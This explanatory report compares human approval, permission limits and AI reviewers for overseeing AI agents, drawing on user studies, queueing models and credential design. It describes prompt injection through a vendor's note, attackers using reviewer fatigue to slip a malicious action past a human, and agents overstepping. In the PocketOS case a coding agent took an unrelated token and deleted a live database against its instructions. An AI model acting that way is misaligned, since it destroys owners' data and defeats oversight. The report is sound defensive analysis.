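In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Running the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero, as it should have been. A clerk reviewing a payment can also choose a check that misses the error, such as carefully confirming the amount when the payee is wrong.

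Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Feedback may have helped. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They checked about as often as before but found more defects when they did. Practice on the tasks could also explain some of the improvement.

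A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

These were small exercises with planted defects, and one task's defect was much harder to find than another's. The participants reviewed finished code and could take their time. A clerk who approves a proposed payment usually has less to inspect, but the error may still be in something the clerk doesn't think to check. Errors can be even harder to notice when an attacker causes them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did work-like tasks such as screening job applicants, and 8.6% noticed that an attacker had compromised their agent.

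### Three designs on one simulated day

Yan recruited US residents who didn't work in the software industry, and analysed results from 113 of them. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

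One group approved or refused every action. Another had an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5. Yan had it judge all 18 actions before the experiment began, so everyone in the group got the same verdicts. It let eight actions run and escalated ten to the participant. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

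The seven overreach actions fared as follows across all the participants in each group:

| | Person approves every action | AI reviewer escalates | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions | 238 | 308 | 245 |
| Ran without a prompt | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Blocked without a prompt | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Approved by the participant | 96 | 142 | 133 |
| Refused by the participant | 142 | 166 | 66 |
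| Total blocked | 142 | 166 | 97 |

The AI reviewer escalated all seven overreach actions to the participants, who blocked them 53.9% of the time. If Yan had made the model's verdicts final, the model would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the tasks required. That is too many refusals for most businesses, though 18 actions are far too few to estimate an error rate.

The group with the AI reviewer did slightly worse than the group asked to approve every action, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Participants who saw ten prompts were no stricter than those who saw 18, although advocates of escalation often expect people to take more care when they see fewer requests. However, 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

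Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, because people can choose to authorise extra actions involving their own money and inbox. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, including a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Between 84% and 100% of the people who saw that request approved it, depending on the group, and some probably thought the call was a good idea.

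Participants didn't always stick to their own preferences. Before the simulated day, they said which example actions an assistant should take freely, ask about or never take. In the group with rules, 56 requests involved overreach that the participant had earlier said should never happen, and participants approved 24 of them. In a company, an employee who approves a payment is spending the company's money, so their approval doesn't show that the payment was authorised.

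Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a company that asks its employees how well a check is working could get the wrong answer.

### Rules that decide and rules that ask

The group with user-written rules blocked 97 of 245 overreach actions, or 39.6%. After adjusting for differences between the actions, Yan estimates that this rate was 20 percentage points lower than when every action required approval, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. The gap with the AI reviewer was about 15 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

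Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. This result therefore doesn't show that limits enforced by software are weak.

When these participants saw an overreach action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. People who had chosen "never" didn't see a prompt, so only the more permissive ones answered. This can explain the higher approval rate, but not why the group blocked less overall, because the total includes the actions their "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

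The "never" rules stopped 31 overreach actions, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. Every action involving private information in the simulation was overreach, so "never" would have been the best choice for that category. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it, but the others could not have known in advance that it was the best choice.

Yan's recruitment of participants is a possible weakness. The software first assigned people to the three groups at random, but Yan then recruited more people for the rules group alone, to bring its size closer to the others. Among the people recruited before that change, the rules group (only 16 people) still blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved everything, so the extra recruitment doesn't seem to have caused the result.

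A $10,000 cap on payments blocks any larger payment without asking anyone, unlike an "ask" rule. The tests of Progent and the Bounded Autonomy Layer, which enforce such limits, didn't include a group of people doing the same job, so they can't show whether limits work better than human approval.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. It starts from a weakness of rules that check one action at a time. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and try to email it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a simple rule would allow the email.

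Their software records what each file came from and checks that record against the user's restriction before the agent sends anything. The researchers ran 120 attacks on each of two small open models. Without the check, the agents carried out an unauthorised action in 52 and 58 of the runs. The check reduced this to six and seven. The agents also finished slightly fewer legitimate tasks with the check. Out of 120 tasks each, one finished 100 instead of 104, and the other 106 instead of 110.

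A rule can therefore catch errors that aren't visible in any single request, if the software has recorded the earlier steps. When the researchers removed some of those records, the software detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. When it also blocked every action it couldn't judge, the agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks. A company whose agent copies data through spreadsheets and email attachments may well have similar gaps in its records.

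### Why people caught 14% in one study and 60% in another

Fatigue from a long run of prompts explains little of the difference between Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants. Even early in a session, the testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, compared with 60% for Yan's participants.

One likely cause is what each person saw. Anthropic's testers had to notice a dangerous command among ordinary ones, and even a short command can hide what it does. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Yan's participants, however, read plain-English descriptions that included the amount, the recipient or the data involved.

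Hossain and colleagues measured how much the approval screen affects people's decisions. They asked 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, to approve or refuse requests in email, shared documents and purchasing. Half of the requests were malicious.

| Screen | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 92% |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 90% |
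| Details, the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps | 68% | 88% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 76% | 86% |

More information helped, although reviewers also refused a few more legitimate requests. The difference between the last two screens is uncertain because its plausible range includes zero. But the gain from the short description to the full log is over 20 points, and the only thing that changed was what reviewers could see.

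People also check more carefully when problems are common. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in a session that could include dozens of harmless ones. In Yan's simulation, seven of the 18 actions were overreach. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of the requests were malicious, and even with the short description, volunteers refused three times the share of harmful requests that Anthropic's testers did.

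Anthropic's testers were also busy with a coding task, which the prompts interrupted. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they had just answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do, so the subject was fresh in their minds. Because the two studies differ in all of these conditions, we can't tell how much of the gap each one explains.

An accounts-payable clerk falls somewhere between the two groups. Payment requests show a name and an amount in plain language, and checking them is the clerk's job, which suggests a catch rate nearer 60%. But wrong payments are rare enough that the clerk may approve hundreds of correct ones before seeing one, which is closer to the situation of Anthropic's testers. Neither 14% nor 60% is therefore a safe estimate of the share of wrong payments the clerk would catch.

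### A field trial in accounts payable

A finance department could get a better estimate from its own payments. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output to find out whether the reviewer catches them. The department could copy its own past mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong company called Northwind, a changed bank account or a second payment of the same invoice. Its payment service would recognise each planted payment and block it if the reviewer missed it. Someone other than the vendor of the AI reviewer should choose the errors.

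If the department ran the fixed limits and the AI reviewer in the background on the same payments, it could see which errors both missed. Only the clerks would need to be randomly assigned. Some would be asked to approve every payment, and others only those the AI reviewer escalates. Within each group, half could see only the payee and the amount, and half could also see the invoice and the supplier search. Each clerk should keep the same arrangement for months, because a habit may take hundreds of approvals to form.

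The planted errors have to be rare so that clerks don't start looking for them, which means the trial has to be large. Distinguishing a 60% catch rate from an 80% one takes about 80 planted errors per group. With one error in every 500 payments, each group would have to handle about 40,000 payments, and more in practice because one clerk's decisions tend to be similar. Few departments process that many in a few months, so several companies might have to pool their results.

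Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge individual performance. Clerks who feared that might refuse anything unusual, which would improve their score but delay legitimate payments. Reporting results only by group would reduce the problem. The department should also wait until the trial ends to tell clerks what they missed, since earlier feedback could change how they check.

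If the test shows that clerks who see every payment stop only about 5% of the errors that the AI reviewer would have passed, as Anthropic's testers did, it would be hard to justify having them approve each one. If clerks who see only escalated payments approve nearly half of the planted errors, as Yan's participants did with overreach, the AI reviewer's objection should block a payment until someone produces evidence that the payment is right.

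## Delay and the capacity of human reviewers

A payment service can check a payment against a $10,000 cap in a few milliseconds, and a second model usually needs a second or two to review it. A clerk might answer in ten seconds or, if the request arrives at lunchtime, in two hours. A single delay rarely matters to the supplier being paid, but an agent may need approval many times in one task, and the clerk may have requests from twenty other agents to answer first.

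### Milliseconds, seconds and hours

Rule checks add a delay small enough to ignore. *AgentWall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for agents on a user's own computer, reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds in a short series of tests, while Fatmi measured about 2 milliseconds. The software around a rule check can take longer than the check itself. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), checking a request's signature and format took under 0.02 milliseconds, but writing the decision to a permanent log took 4 to 12 milliseconds. In *Sapien* (2026), intercepting and logging each call added 15 to 45 milliseconds.

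An AI reviewer can delay an agent by more than a second at each step. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) timed one on 277 steps of agents' work. The agent alone took 3.75 seconds per step, and the review added 1.57 seconds. A smaller model took only 0.15 seconds, but it answered just "safe" or "unsafe", so a person who received an escalated action would have to work out the problem without an explanation. In *Parallax* (2026), half of the AI reviews took 2.1 seconds or less, and 99% took 4.8 seconds or less.

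Faster models can be less accurate. *NEXUS* (2026) compared a small monitor, which decided in 0.2 milliseconds, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which took about 1.2 seconds. GPT-4o scored 0.956 and the monitor 0.881 on a measure that combines missed dangers and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many seconds its reviewer adds. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the feature "may have a small impact" on the latency of tool calls. Most reviews probably end at the classifier's quick first stage, but some harmless actions go on to the slower second one. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI monitors the latency that Auto-review adds.

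People's response times vary far more. Many of the available measurements come from reviews of agents' pull requests. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of the agents' accepted pull requests took no more than six minutes to be accepted. Those that drew a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Bots accept or close some pull requests, so these times don't always reflect a person's decision.

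Rejections seem to take longer than acceptances. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for slow software and found a median of 1.2 hours for acceptances and 24.3 hours for rejections. Some of the rejections were pull requests that got no response, because Devin, a coding agent, closes its own pull requests after a week without activity.

A request can wait a long time and still get a cursory review. In the study of 400 code reviewers by Yu and colleagues, the median time to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the reviewers wrote fewer comments. The researchers' best explanation is that requests sat longer in the queue and reviewers spent less time reading them.

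### The delay over a whole task

The effect on a task depends on how many actions need a check. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their everyday work. To answer one request from a user, the agent made a median of 2 tool calls and a mean of 10.8, and one request in ten needed 30 or more. If every call had to pass a check, and the calls ran one after another, the checks would add roughly this much time:

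| Check on every call | 2 calls | 10.8 calls | 30 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 10 milliseconds | 0.02 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| AI reviewer, 1.57 seconds | 3 seconds | 17 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Person who answers in one minute | 2 minutes | 11 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Person who answers in two hours | 4 hours | 22 hours | 60 hours |

The average request in this study took 4.3 minutes, so the AI reviewer would lengthen it by about 7%. Even a human reviewer who always answered within a minute would lengthen it to 15 minutes.

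The times in the table cover only the check itself, but an agent also needs time to respond to an objection. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) measured the combined delay with an AI reviewer that gives the agent feedback on its tool calls. In tasks of about 40 turns, the mean time per task rose from 159 to 384 seconds, an increase of nearly six seconds per turn.

Rules can also slow a task down even when each check is fast. *Sapien* compares its system with a fixed list of permitted tools. When that list lacked a tool that the agent treated as necessary, the agent kept trying until it reached a limit of 200 retries. In *Sapien*'s system, a model writes a policy for each task, which took 43 to 100 seconds on the short tasks in AgentDojo. A finance department that writes its payment rules once would avoid the delay of generating a policy for each task.

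A few extra seconds don't matter for most business agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed practitioners and found that 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, while another 17% had no set limit. Many of these agents do background work that would take a person much longer. Only five of the 20 deployments in its interviews, including voice agents, needed an immediate response.

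### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

In April 2026 Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of how Codex runs inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review checked the other 720 and blocked seven. The agent then found a safer way to continue in four cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three.

If a person needed one minute per request, the same 10,000 actions would require very different amounts of labour:

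| What the person reviews | Requests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 167 hours |
| Every action that leaves the sandbox | 720 | 12 hours |
| Only what the agent and Auto-review leave unresolved | 3 | 3 minutes |

The sandbox alone saves 155 of the 167 hours, and auto-review by an AI saves nearly all of the remaining 12. Auto-review may still make the bigger difference to a developer, because 720 interruptions disrupt other work beyond the minute each one takes to answer.

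Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the work and on how a company sets up its sandbox. An accounts-payable agent can read invoices and match them to bank records inside a sandbox, but it has to leave the sandbox to make a payment. If 2,000 of its 10,000 actions moved money or changed a supplier's details, a person would need 33 hours to review them at one minute each. A clerk who opens the invoice and checks the supplier file would probably need longer. At five minutes each, even 720 requests would take 60 hours. The snapshot measures the labour saved but not the risk taken, because it doesn't show whether the 713 approvals were correct.

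### How a queue forms

Twelve hours of reviewing sounds manageable for two clerks on one day, but requests don't arrive exactly when a clerk is free. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to people who review AI systems' work. The simplest version has one reviewer:

mean time per request = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Suppose a clerk can handle 60 requests an hour. If 50 arrive each hour, the average request takes 6 minutes, including both the wait and the review. If 57 arrive, it takes 20 minutes, so a 14% increase in work more than triples the delay. At 59 requests an hour the average is a full hour, and at 60 or more the queue keeps growing for as long as that rate continues.

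These times apply to each step that needs approval. An agent with ten such steps that must run one after another would wait a total of an hour for approval at 50 requests an hour, and 3 hours 20 minutes at 57.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, that one person answers them faster on average than they arrive, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It gives a long-run average, which a queue that starts empty each morning may not reach by the end of the clerk's day. Real waits could be longer if all the agents start work at nine o'clock. They could be shorter if the clerk serves only a few agents, because an agent waiting for an answer sends no new requests.

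Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula that allows any pattern of review times:

mean wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean review time

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. An exponential distribution has a c² of 1, which gives a five-minute wait and, with the one-minute review, the 6 minutes above. If every review took exactly one minute, c² would be 0 and the total would fall to 3.5 minutes.

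Now suppose that 95% of reviews take 30 seconds and the other 5% take ten and a half minutes, because the clerk phones the supplier. The average review still takes one minute, but the average request now takes about 15 minutes, including the wait. Those phone calls may be worth making, but they delay the requests waiting behind them.

At 57 requests an hour, a second clerk on the same queue would cut the average delay from 20 minutes to about 1.3. Each clerk would then have no request to review for just over half the day. This spare time keeps the waits short, though a manager might see it as waste.

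### When more requests make review worse

Busy reviewers may also have good reason to check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer inspects a piece of AI work only if its chance of error is above θ / (κK), where θ is the value of the reviewer's time, κ is how effectively the reviewer finds errors, and K is the loss from missing one. A longer queue raises θ because each minute of checking delays everything behind it. In one example, risky work becomes more common and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer stops checking items with a 20% chance of error and approves them without inspection.

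Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, adds fatigue and argues that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can lower safety. Turan's guard, a mix of rules and a language model, scores each proposed action for risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run, and the rest go to a person. That person catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%:

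reliability after ℓ requests = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. The share caught falls to half by the 50th request and is a fifth from the 65th onwards. The guard has to escalate enough requests that dangerous actions don't run without review, but not so many that the reviewer is already tired when the dangerous ones arrive.

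Turan simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
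| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action is worse in all three cases. But the safest setting still sends about two-thirds of the actions to a person, so the result does not justify nearly eliminating human review.

An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the reviewer has seen 44 requests after 50 harmless actions, and the attack succeeds about 40% of the time. If the guard escalates only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the success rate begins to rise. Escalating fewer routine actions helps only if the guard still escalates the malicious one.

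All these results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. As Turan acknowledges, the central finding follows directly from the assumption that reliability falls with each request. If reliability stayed constant, escalating everything would be safest. Turan chose the two-point decline and the 20% floor without fitting either to data. The simulated reviewer never recovers, whereas a human reviewer takes breaks and goes home. Two-thirds of the 125 actions count as dangerous, so the percentages can't be applied to a normal day, when nearly every request is harmless.

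The evidence from people is limited and mixed. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which fits the model, but Yan's participants were no stricter with 10 prompts than with 18.

Turan excludes work in which the right answer eventually becomes known, such as detecting bank fraud, because a company can measure people and software against the outcomes and use whichever does better. Many supplier payments are like this, since a supplier such as Northwind Logistics will complain if its $48,000 doesn't arrive.

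### Shorter waits and what they cost

A company can limit how much reaches its reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that once the volume of AI output persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity, their review exists in name only. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. Above that load, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This makes agents wait when they might otherwise have received a quick, careless approval. The delay seems worthwhile for payments, though the department will notice it and may never learn about the errors it prevented.

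AI reviewers benefit from the same approach. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) settles most decisions with fast checks and calls a model for only 3.1%. This cuts the average added time per task from 2.4 to 0.073 seconds.

Batching reduces interruptions but not waits. If the clerk reviews payments once an hour, a request waits half an hour on average before the clerk starts. That delay doesn't matter when the bill is due in two weeks. But a task with ten approvals in sequence would take about nine and a half hours, because after each approval the agent soon needs another and has to wait for the next batch.

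An asynchronous queue makes long waits cheaper. If an agent checks for an answer at intervals, each check adds the cost of a model call. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a shared task board where the agent posts its request, stops, and resumes when the answer arrives, so the cost is two turns however long the person takes.

The turn after the wait may be expensive, though. AI providers keep recent conversations in a temporary store, and a model can reread text from it at roughly a tenth of the normal price. Zhu and colleagues found that people often pause for longer than the store keeps the text, so the model has to process the conversation again at full price.

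Approving a plan can replace many separate approvals. At 50 requests an hour, one decision on a ten-step task would take six minutes instead of an hour, if reviewing the plan took no longer than reviewing a single step. As with the Northwind plan, though, the clerk can't see errors the agent has yet to make. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Devin asks for approval of its plan and then of the finished code. In accounts payable, the clerk could approve the plan and then the finished payment file.

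The agent can also do other work while it waits. *AsyncTool* (2026) tests whether agents can start a second task while a tool call is pending and return to the first when the result arrives. An accounts-payable agent with this ability could prepare 59 other invoices while the clerk looks into Northwind. But it would also keep adding requests to the clerk's queue, unlike an agent that stops and waits. The other work also must not depend on the pending decision. If the agent has already marked the Northwind invoice as paid and the clerk refuses the payment, someone has to correct the accounts.

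### Anthropic's productivity figures

Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise adopters "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). It doesn't say whether it compared these users with their own earlier work or with other people. Neither this figure nor the speed-up reported for the Bounded Autonomy Layer comes with a measured comparison that outsiders can assess.

The difference may partly reflect who adopts auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs three or four sessions at once. One night the engineer left an agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Someone with that much work suited to agents might produce more than their colleagues under any approval system.

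People also switch modes depending on the task. The same engineer goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and an engineer at Gusto does so for live infrastructure. If the slow, delicate work stays under manual approval, auto mode will look faster than it is.

Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If both figures are right, removing most of the interruptions increased output by only a quarter, which suggests that approvals weren't the main limit on developers' output. The comparison is rough because the ninefold figure covers all Claude Code use.

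A colleague usually has to review a pull request before the work is finished. If a team receives 50 units of review work an hour and can handle 60, a 25% increase brings the load to 62.5, and the queue keeps growing. Mistakes that come back for repair add more work. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few tasks come back needing long repairs. Waits then get longer unless the team was already busy more than about 76% of the time without AI.

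The 25% figure could still be right. Long unattended runs are impossible if somebody has to approve each command, so some gain is likely. The size of the gain in accepted, working software is unknown.

### Measurements that would settle the trade-off

A company could compare human approval, fixed permission limits and AI review by randomly assigning similar tasks to each. For each method, it should count the work that colleagues accept and that still needs no repair a month later, and record the hours people spend on reviews and corrections.

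For each request, the software should record when the agent asked, when the reviewer opened the request, when the reviewer decided and when the agent resumed. The company can then separate waiting time from reading time, which Yu and colleagues couldn't do with their data. The company also needs figures for its busiest hours, since a reviewer whose average daily workload is manageable may still face a long queue every Friday afternoon.

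To test Turan's model, the finance department would need to vary the workload in the planted-error trial described earlier. It could randomly assign its clerks 20, 60 or 120 requests a day. If clerks catch the same share of errors at all three workloads, fatigue is no reason to escalate fewer requests. If the share drops sharply above 60, the department has found a limit for its own clerks and should set the number of approvals accordingly.

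Anthropic and OpenAI could help by publishing the median and 95th-percentile times for their reviewers and the share of actions reviewed. A buyer could then work out the delay for its own tasks, though it would still have to estimate what that delay costs. A delay in approving a supplier's bill costs almost nothing until the due date, but a delay in letting an agent restart a failed payment server can cost thousands of dollars a minute.

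## What data and credentials each design exposes

To judge the Northwind payment, a reviewer needs the invoice and the supplier records, which contain bank details. An effective check may therefore copy confidential data to another person, server or company. The agent also needs a credential to make the payment, and anyone who obtains that credential may be able to make payments too.

### Who receives what

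Much of the exposure happens before any check begins, because the agent's model usually runs on an outside provider's servers. That provider receives the employee's instruction, the two supplier records from the search, the tool call, and the invoice if the agent opens it. The table shows the additional exposure from each design, assuming the company gives the reviewer enough evidence to catch the error.

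| | Human approval | Permission limits | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A clerk | A policy service | A second model |
| What the checker receives | The proposed payment, the invoice and both supplier records | The employee's identity, the amount, and the bank accounts of the payee and on the invoice | The instruction and tool calls, plus the invoice and search results if the company allows it |
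| Outside companies that may get a copy | The email or chat provider that carries the request | The cloud provider that runs the policy service | The second model's provider |
| Extra access needed | A login to the approval screen | Read access to the invoice record | Read access to invoices, if the reviewer fetches them itself |
| What the log may keep | The clerk's name, the decision and the evidence shown | The rule, its inputs and the result | The verdict, the reasons and the material reviewed |

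Permission limits expose the least. A rule that compares two account numbers doesn't need the rest of the invoice, and the company can run it on its own servers. Human approval may not expose anything new either, since accounts-payable clerks already handle invoices. But if the approval request includes the invoice in a chat message, the bank details stay in the chat history. Sending only a link to a login-protected screen avoids this.

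None of the three checkers needs the payment credential, but an agent that can ask people questions might still request one. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that agents can use such questions to obtain passwords or other sensitive information. An employee who is used to answering the agent might type a banking password into the conversation, and the model's provider would then receive it.

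### More context for the reviewer

People usually judge better with more context, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did so when they could see a full log. But more context can make an AI reviewer's judgments worse. This happened with Anthropic's classifier when it also read the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic's engineers suspect that the extra text is harder to follow and gives the agent more chances to influence the verdict through its own account.

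They also withhold tool results from the classifier because an attacker can put instructions in them. Without them, the classifier can't tell where an identifier came from. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the agent may have found it in a query or made it up, and the tool call looks the same either way.

Anthropic accepts this drawback, which seems reasonable for coding because a command that sends passwords to an outside address is wrong whatever prompted it. In accounts payable, however, the origin of an account number is often the main thing to check. The number in the Northwind tool call could have come from the supplier file or a fraudulent invoice, or the model could have made it up, and the employee's instruction doesn't help the classifier tell which.

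Tool results, including the supplier's bank details, still leave the company when they are withheld from the classifier. The agent's model reads them, and Anthropic's filter for prompt injections scans them on its servers. Withholding them protects the classifier from manipulation but doesn't keep the data confidential.

A company can reduce both risks by giving the reviewer facts instead of documents. Ordinary software could compare the records and report that the search matched two suppliers, that the account belongs to Northwind Ltd, and that the invoice lists a different account. This report contains no account numbers and no text that an attacker wrote. A forged invoice could still make the accounts match, but any instructions in it wouldn't reach the reviewer.

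The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which facts matter. A report on bank accounts wouldn't include the employee's request that the agent hold all Northwind payments during a dispute. The reviewer would still need the employee's messages, which are less likely than an invoice to contain an attacker's text.

### Whose credentials the agent uses

The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it act as the employee, using the employee's password or login session, which NIST describes as a common pattern. If the agent then pays Northwind Ltd, the payment service records that the employee made the payment, and an audit can't tell the agent's actions from the employee's. An agent that runs under an employee's account on a laptop causes the same problem, and it can also use everything else the account can reach.

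A service account belongs to software instead of a person. If the accounts-payable agent has its own, the log shows which payments the agent made and which ones employees made themselves. But the log may not show which employee gave the instruction, or which agent acted if several share the account. The account also needs enough access for everyone it serves. Unless other software checks the employee's permissions, someone who isn't allowed to make payments could get the agent to make one.

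The third option is a short-lived delegated token, a temporary credential that lets the agent act for a particular employee. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting limited access. The employee logs in to an authorisation server and approves the access the agent requests. The server gives the agent a code, which the agent exchanges for a token after proving its own identity. The agent presents the token to the payment service and never receives the employee's password.

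The token identifies the agent and the employee in separate fields. Of the three options, only this one lets an audit separate the agent's acts from the employee's and still trace each act to whoever delegated it. The payment service has to record both fields, as Kasselman and colleagues require. If it records only the employee's name, an audit can't tell whether the agent or the employee acted.

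Expiry limits the damage if someone steals the token. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents, because these fixed strings usually last a long time and work for anyone who has them. But even a token that lasts only an hour could allow many payments. Kasselman and colleagues therefore suggest that software inside the payment system should exchange the agent's token for a transaction token, which works for a single transaction with fixed details. An attacker who found one for a $48,000 payment in a log file couldn't use it to send $58,000. The transaction token wouldn't prevent the original mistake, because the employee's delegation is still valid when the agent picks the wrong Northwind.

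Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model have no access to any credentials. The software around the model can add the credential after the model has written the tool call, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal it. Agents can also expose credentials without an attack. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, to an internal computing cluster. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a separate proxy handles the GitHub login, and the credentials never enter the agent's sandbox.

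Under these recommendations, the authorisation server has to obtain or record the approval, for example by sending a notification to the employee's phone. Clicking "approve" in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorisation, because a faulty agent could report an approval that nobody gave.

Delegated tokens can expose some personal data, because a common format lets every service that receives the token read the employee's identifier and any other details inside. When privacy matters, Kasselman and colleagues prefer tokens that reveal nothing by themselves and that a service checks by asking the authorisation server. They also cite existing advice to log a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the token itself.

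These recommendations are not yet a finished standard. People at six companies, including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, wrote the July 2026 draft. The IETF, an internet standards body, reports on its *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* page that one of its working groups has adopted the draft and that a successor has replaced it. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that OAuth already has a field for the party acting on someone's behalf, but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token. A company whose agent works across several systems should therefore check that each system records the agent's identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still collecting comments for its own project on the subject, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is its term for AI).

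### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The founder and Railway each have a reason to blame someone else, but their accounts agree on the main events.

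The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, so it looked for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to his whole account. The agent used it to delete the volume with a single command, and the volume turned out to hold the live data.

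Railway's API, the interface that other software uses, carried out the command at once. Anyone who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The backups seemed to be gone too, and PocketOS restored a copy three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

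Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). It also changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours.

PocketOS had given the agent safety rules, and the agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Neither stopped it from deleting the volume. When Crane asked why it had done so, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

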